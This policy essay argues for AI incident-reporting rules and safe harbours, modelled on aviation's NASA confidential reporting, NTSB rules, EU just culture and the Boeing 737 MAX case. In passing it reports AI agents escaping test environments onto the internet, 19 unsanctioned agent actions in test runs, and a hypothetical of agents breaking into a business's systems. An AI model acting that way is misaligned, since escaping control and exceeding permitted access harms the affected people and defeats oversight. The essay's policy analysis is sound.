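Common disclosure rules would reduce the penalty for candour more directly, because a company stands out less for admitting an incident if its competitors have to admit theirs. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the SEC to define which AI incidents, such as systematic model failures and major outages, companies must disclose as material to investors. They base the proposal on the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents.

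Clear rules also make it harder for managers to profit from a delay. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an undisclosed cyberattack when state law clearly required them to report it than when disclosure was left to their judgement.

The SEC has so far declined to write rules specifically for AI. Such rules would not cover most private developers and would probably leave out much of the harm to people who aren't investors. They might also make companies' disclosures longer without making them more informative. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn about cyber risks regardless of their exposure, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

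McGregor advises governments to start by collecting reports of AI security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software flaws and companies are less likely to resist. This would cover most of the breakouts of 2026 but leave out most harm to chatbot users, which companies have more reason to conceal because it more often leads to a lawsuit.

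## Protection for those who report: the aviation model

People who want more candid reports from AI developers often point to aviation, which gives pilots limited protection from punishment when they admit mistakes. Airlines and other operators must report accidents and serious incidents immediately, and they face legal penalties if they don't. For lesser events, pilots and other staff can file confidential reports that protect them from some penalties, but only if they report promptly and did not break the rules on purpose.

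### What operators must report

In the United States, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident. The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone for causing them. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Operators must also report certain incidents in which nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight, an airliner landing on the wrong runway, or the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays.

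Most items on the list describe something a crew can observe. An airline doesn't have to decide who was at fault or how close the aircraft came to disaster, whereas a developer must make that kind of judgment when it applies California's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first notice needs only basic facts, such as the time, the place and the number of people hurt. The operator must send a full report on an accident within ten days, but sends one on an incident only if the NTSB asks. Meanwhile, it must preserve the wreckage, the flight recordings and its internal documents about the event. California's AI law has no equivalent preservation rule, so it would not have stopped a developer from wiping the message board that OpenAI's agents used.

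An operator that breaks these rules can face a civil penalty, which Congress originally set at up to $1,000 a day. That is trivial for an airline, but crashes are hard to hide, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend the certificate an airline needs to fly.

### NASA's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other pilots.

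The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and offered to waive penalties for most people who used it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts how the programme failed. Aviation groups believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study, and most of them opposed the programme. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

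Anyone can send a report to NASA. A NASA analyst may phone the reporter for more detail, and then removes everything that could identify the people involved. NASA stamps the part of the form that shows the reporter's name, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask for these reports and cannot use them, or information derived from them, to penalize anyone.

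Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions. NASA forwards these to the authorities with the names still attached.

The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from radar. It will then waive the fine or suspension if the person who filed the report meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
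- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The original waiver was broader and covered everyone involved in a reported event, whoever had filed the report. In 1979, the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

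Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that the agency itself had caused about 28% of the lost cases by not checking with NASA in time. Under the compromise that followed, the FAA kept the waiver but limited it to the person who files the report, excluded people with earlier violations, and could put the new violation on record.

### One pilot's mistake

Suppose that an airline captain, told to stop climbing at 10,000 feet, misreads the autopilot and climbs to 10,600. No other aircraft is nearby.

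1. The controller sees the error on radar and tells the captain about a possible violation. The FAA now knows, but the captain can still qualify for the waiver, as the pilots' association AOPA explains.
2. The airline checks whether it must notify the NTSB. It would have to if the crew had needed to obey an automatic collision warning to avoid a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. In this case it doesn't.
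3. Within ten days, the captain tells NASA that the autopilot's display was confusing. If other crews report the same problem, NASA can send an alert to the FAA and the manufacturer.
4. The FAA investigates, using the radar data and the controller's account. It may be satisfied with extra training. If it proposes a 30-day suspension instead, the captain produces NASA's receipt and keeps flying. The violation stays on the captain's record, however, as the magazine Midwest Flyer points out.
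5. Three years later, the captain makes a similar mistake and reports it. The FAA can now suspend the captain's licence because of the earlier finding.

If the captain had climbed too high on purpose, the waiver would not have applied, but the FAA still could not have used the report as evidence. If the aircraft had hit another, NASA would have given investigators the report and the captain's name.

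### When a company breaks the rules

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program with the FAA and their unions. A committee with a member from the airline, the FAA and the union usually decides whether to accept an employee's report and deal with the problem through training or other corrective steps. Conklin, a lawyer, warns that these programs do not give blanket immunity either.

A company can report its own violations through the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. The FAA will not seek a civil penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the company reported it promptly, before the agency found out. The company must also have stopped the violation immediately and agreed a lasting fix with the FAA. This programme resembles the safe harbours that AI policy researchers have proposed more closely than NASA's does.

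The aviation model has also gone badly wrong. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required crack inspections on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying them, and they made another 1,451 flights before the inspections were finished. The FAA proposed a fine only in 2008, after two of its inspectors had raised the alarm, and Southwest paid $7.5 million. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting that its agents had escaped from a test and then letting the test continue. A safe harbour therefore needs an official who will check that the company has stopped the unsafe activity it reported.

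### Accident reports in court

Federal law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. In its rules, the board interprets the ban as covering its conclusions about the cause, but not the factual reports its investigators write. A victim's family can therefore use those factual reports, along with maintenance records and witness testimony, but has to find its own experts to prove what caused the crash.

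This arrangement lets investigators say what they think went wrong without deciding who should pay. The family also loses fairly little, because the most important evidence is still available.

### Just culture in Europe

The European Union combines compulsory reporting with protection for those who report. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and other staff have 72 hours to report events on an official list that could pose a significant risk to safety. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally its final results within three months. Member states set the penalties for breaking these rules.

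The regulation also sets out the principle of just culture, under which staff should not face punishment for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience. This protection does not cover gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts. Governments generally may not take action over an inadvertent violation they learned of only through a report. Employers may not penalize staff for what they report, and employees can complain to a national body if this happens.

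These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a serious and obvious disregard for a clear risk. National criminal law also overrides them, so a prosecutor could still investigate a pilot who reports an error in good faith.

### Does protection bring in more reports?

NASA's system received more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s, although its designers had expected 2,000. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives an annual total of about 32,000, and the total for 2017 was 94,302, according to AOPA. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of about 11,000 a month for the first half of 2025.

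Protection alone can't explain this growth, because the waiver has hardly changed since 1979. There are now more flights, reporters can file online, and airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their own schemes.

Rule changes give better evidence. According to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968), many people did not report near collisions before 1968 because they feared punishment. The agency offered them immunity for a year, judged the results a success and extended the offer. But it was assessing its own policy, and the announcement included no figures.

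The failed programme of 1975 and NASA's successful one of 1976 both offered a waiver of penalties. The main difference was who held the reports, although NASA's programme also had the support of the major aviation groups. When the FAA narrowed the waiver three years later, the long-term growth in reports continued. According to AOPA, about 42% of the reports don't involve rule violations, so many people report even when they have no penalty to avoid.

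William Reynard, who directed NASA's reporting system, similarly argues in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that a reporting system could conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but that a promise not to use the reports against people is essential. The evidence mostly supports this view, though nobody has run a controlled test. Keeping reports away from the enforcer seems to have mattered more than how much punishment the enforcer waived.

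### Do more reports prevent accidents?

Some reports lead to repairs. In 1979, one of NASA's alerts prompted a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery in wet weather. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, but acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since 1976, but warning systems and crew training also improved over that period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement in safety came from the reports.

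Reports also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that planes and helicopters had come worryingly close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years, including 85 very close calls. Senator Tim Kaine asked what the FAA had been doing with this information, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025).

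An authority can also use reports to find out whether a fix has worked. *Near Mid-Air Collisions*, a 1989 study by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, describes how near collisions around Los Angeles fell after the FAA reorganized the airspace. But the FAA's other attempts to measure improvements this way had mixed results.

A fall in reports is hard to interpret. Companies in the charter foundation's programme filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The foundation thinks that safety may have improved or that fewer people may have taken part. A regulator would face the same uncertainty if an AI developer's reports dropped by a third.

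GovAI recommends requiring AI developers to plan how to fix each failure and having someone check that they do it. The Reagan National collision is a good reason to do this, since the dangerous route stayed open even though information about the danger existed.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing was not open about the 737 MAX, despite aviation's protections for those who report. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing designed it for a narrow range of high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds, such as just after take-off. An FAA group decides what training pilots need, and Boeing has admitted that two of its technical pilots deceived that group about the change. The group removed MCAS from its report, so American airlines' manuals did not mention the software.

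Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the training requirements light, because it had promised Southwest a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. In 2017, Boeing's engineers also found that a warning meant to show when two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, but the company did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on two flights that then crashed, killing 346 people in total. Between the crashes, some American pilots complained about the MAX through NASA's reporting system, and one called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The reporting channel for pilots worked, but the most important facts were in Boeing's files.

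In January 2021, federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the case. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and $243.6 million to the government as a criminal penalty. In 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The Justice Department later settled for about $1.1 billion without a guilty plea. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, over the objections of some of the families. He said he disagreed that the settlement served the public interest but that he had no power to block it.

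Prosecutors tried only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX. His lawyers said he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him enough about MCAS. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's directors settled the shareholders' suit against them with their insurers' money.

A safe harbour would probably not have changed Boeing's decisions before the crashes, because the company wanted to avoid a training requirement and an honest report would have made one more likely. In 2020, Congress required aircraft makers to disclose safety-critical information of this kind, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each knowing violation. That maximum is the same as California's for an unreported AI incident, and it is small compared with what Boeing stood to gain by withholding the information.

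### Protecting people and protecting companies

NASA's system mainly protects individuals who have made a mistake. Proposals for AI would mostly protect companies, so the evidence from aviation supports them less strongly than it first appears. Pilots have an unusually good reason to report a hazard, because they could die if it recurs. An AI company has lawyers who can work out whether disclosure is in its interest, and a safe harbour could cover its executives' deliberate decisions, such as launching before the tests were complete.

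A confidential channel for AI developers' staff would be closer to the aviation model. It could have helped the OpenAI employees who saw agents on the internet in May, if they believed their managers had not understood the danger. But the American waiver would offer them little, since the state AI laws do not fine individual employees. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs, so the European ban on penalizing staff for reporting would suit them better.

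Such a channel would not replace whistleblower protection. NASA (2017) describes its own system as a way to learn and detect safety problems, not as a system for whistleblowing or enforcement. An employee who believes the company is breaking the law needs to report it to someone who can act on it.

Removing names would also work less well for AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of the test might be enough to identify the developer. To win the industry's support in 1976, the FAA agreed to leave the airline and aircraft type out of the database. An AI incident database that left out the developer and the model would lose much of its value.

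### Proposals for AI

GovAI recommends trying safe harbours on a small scale to encourage early and candid reports. A trial is sensible because so much of the evidence comes from aircraft pilots rather than companies. The authority would learn most by comparing the protected reports with the developers' own logs, since a count of reports alone would not show what companies had left out.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposes shielding companies from liability for what they report, perhaps on the model of safe harbours in environmental and financial regulation. Government officials would know which company had sent each report. Other developers and outside experts would sometimes see a version without the name, though they might still guess it. Only developers that contribute information would receive any. Under a voluntary scheme, they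 might pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they kept taking part. If reporting were compulsory, the law could punish negligent or deliberate misreporting.

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis also argues for keeping incident reporting separate from liability, as aviation does. This is easiest if one body receives the reports and another imposes the penalties. Illinois has done the opposite by sending every report to its Attorney General.

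The Indian government's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, propose a national database to which organizations could report incidents without fear of penalties. This might collect many useful accounts of minor failures. But a company that wanted to hide a serious incident would lose nothing by not reporting it, so the database could not replace mandatory reporting.

An AI law could include both mandatory reporting and a protected channel. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that confusing them produces badly designed systems. A break-in to another company's computers could require immediate notice, as a plane crash does, while failed escape attempts by an AI could go to the protected channel. There would be plenty to report, since Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security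 Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten test runs.

### What a safe harbour should protect

The main objection to safe harbours is that they could let guilty companies escape punishment. A developer might ignore warnings for two months, report the break-in that followed and claim immunity for both. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, treats liability for severe harm "with no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop for the framework's other duties.

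This is a strong objection to blanket immunity, which aviation doesn't offer. An AI safe harbour could have similar exclusions for deliberate violations, serious harm and companies that have recently broken the same rule. It could also exclude a company that kept a test running after its staff saw the danger.

A second problem is that if a report is confidential and no court can see it, the people harmed may never learn what happened or be able to prove it. The solution is to protect the report but not the facts in it. A victim could not quote the company's report in court, but could still demand the agents' transcripts and question the engineers, much as a crash victim's family can use an airline's maintenance records. The law would have to make the developer preserve its records and tell the victims about the incident. Otherwise, a company could put its only honest account into a protected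 report and delete the other evidence.

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the exemption doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to write as little as possible. SB 53 also gives victims no right to be told about the incident.

The FAA may not use a report to NASA or any information derived from it, and copying this rule for AI would be dangerous. In aviation, the rule rarely lets a careless pilot escape, because the FAA often has radar data or a witness. But when an AI incident happens inside a company, the company's report may be the authority's only clue. If the authority could not use anything it found by following that clue, one report could protect the company from every later investigation. An AI law should keep the report itself out of evidence but let investigators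 find the underlying records.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, is a useful model because it protects companies rather than individuals. A company's required report about a cyberattack cannot be used as evidence in court, and nobody can sue the company merely for submitting it. A company that fails to report loses this protection, and the government can subpoena the information and pass it to regulators or prosecutors.

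Suppose a developer's AI agents break into a small business's computer systems during a test. The developer stops the test, tells the business and sends a complete report within 72 hours. Under a rule of this kind, the state would waive any fine for an honest lapse in the developer's safety procedures, but the business could still sue for its losses and use the logs as evidence. If the report left out that the developer's staff had seen the same behaviour two months earlier, the developer would lose the waiver and owe a further fine for the misleading report.

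Late reports are harder to deal with, because a company that has already missed the deadline still needs a reason to come forward. The law could treat the waiver and the limit on evidence separately. A company that reported late, but before anyone else had found out, would pay a reduced fine, and its report would still be inadmissible in court. A company that waited until a journalist or a victim contacted it would pay the full fine, and its report could be used in court.
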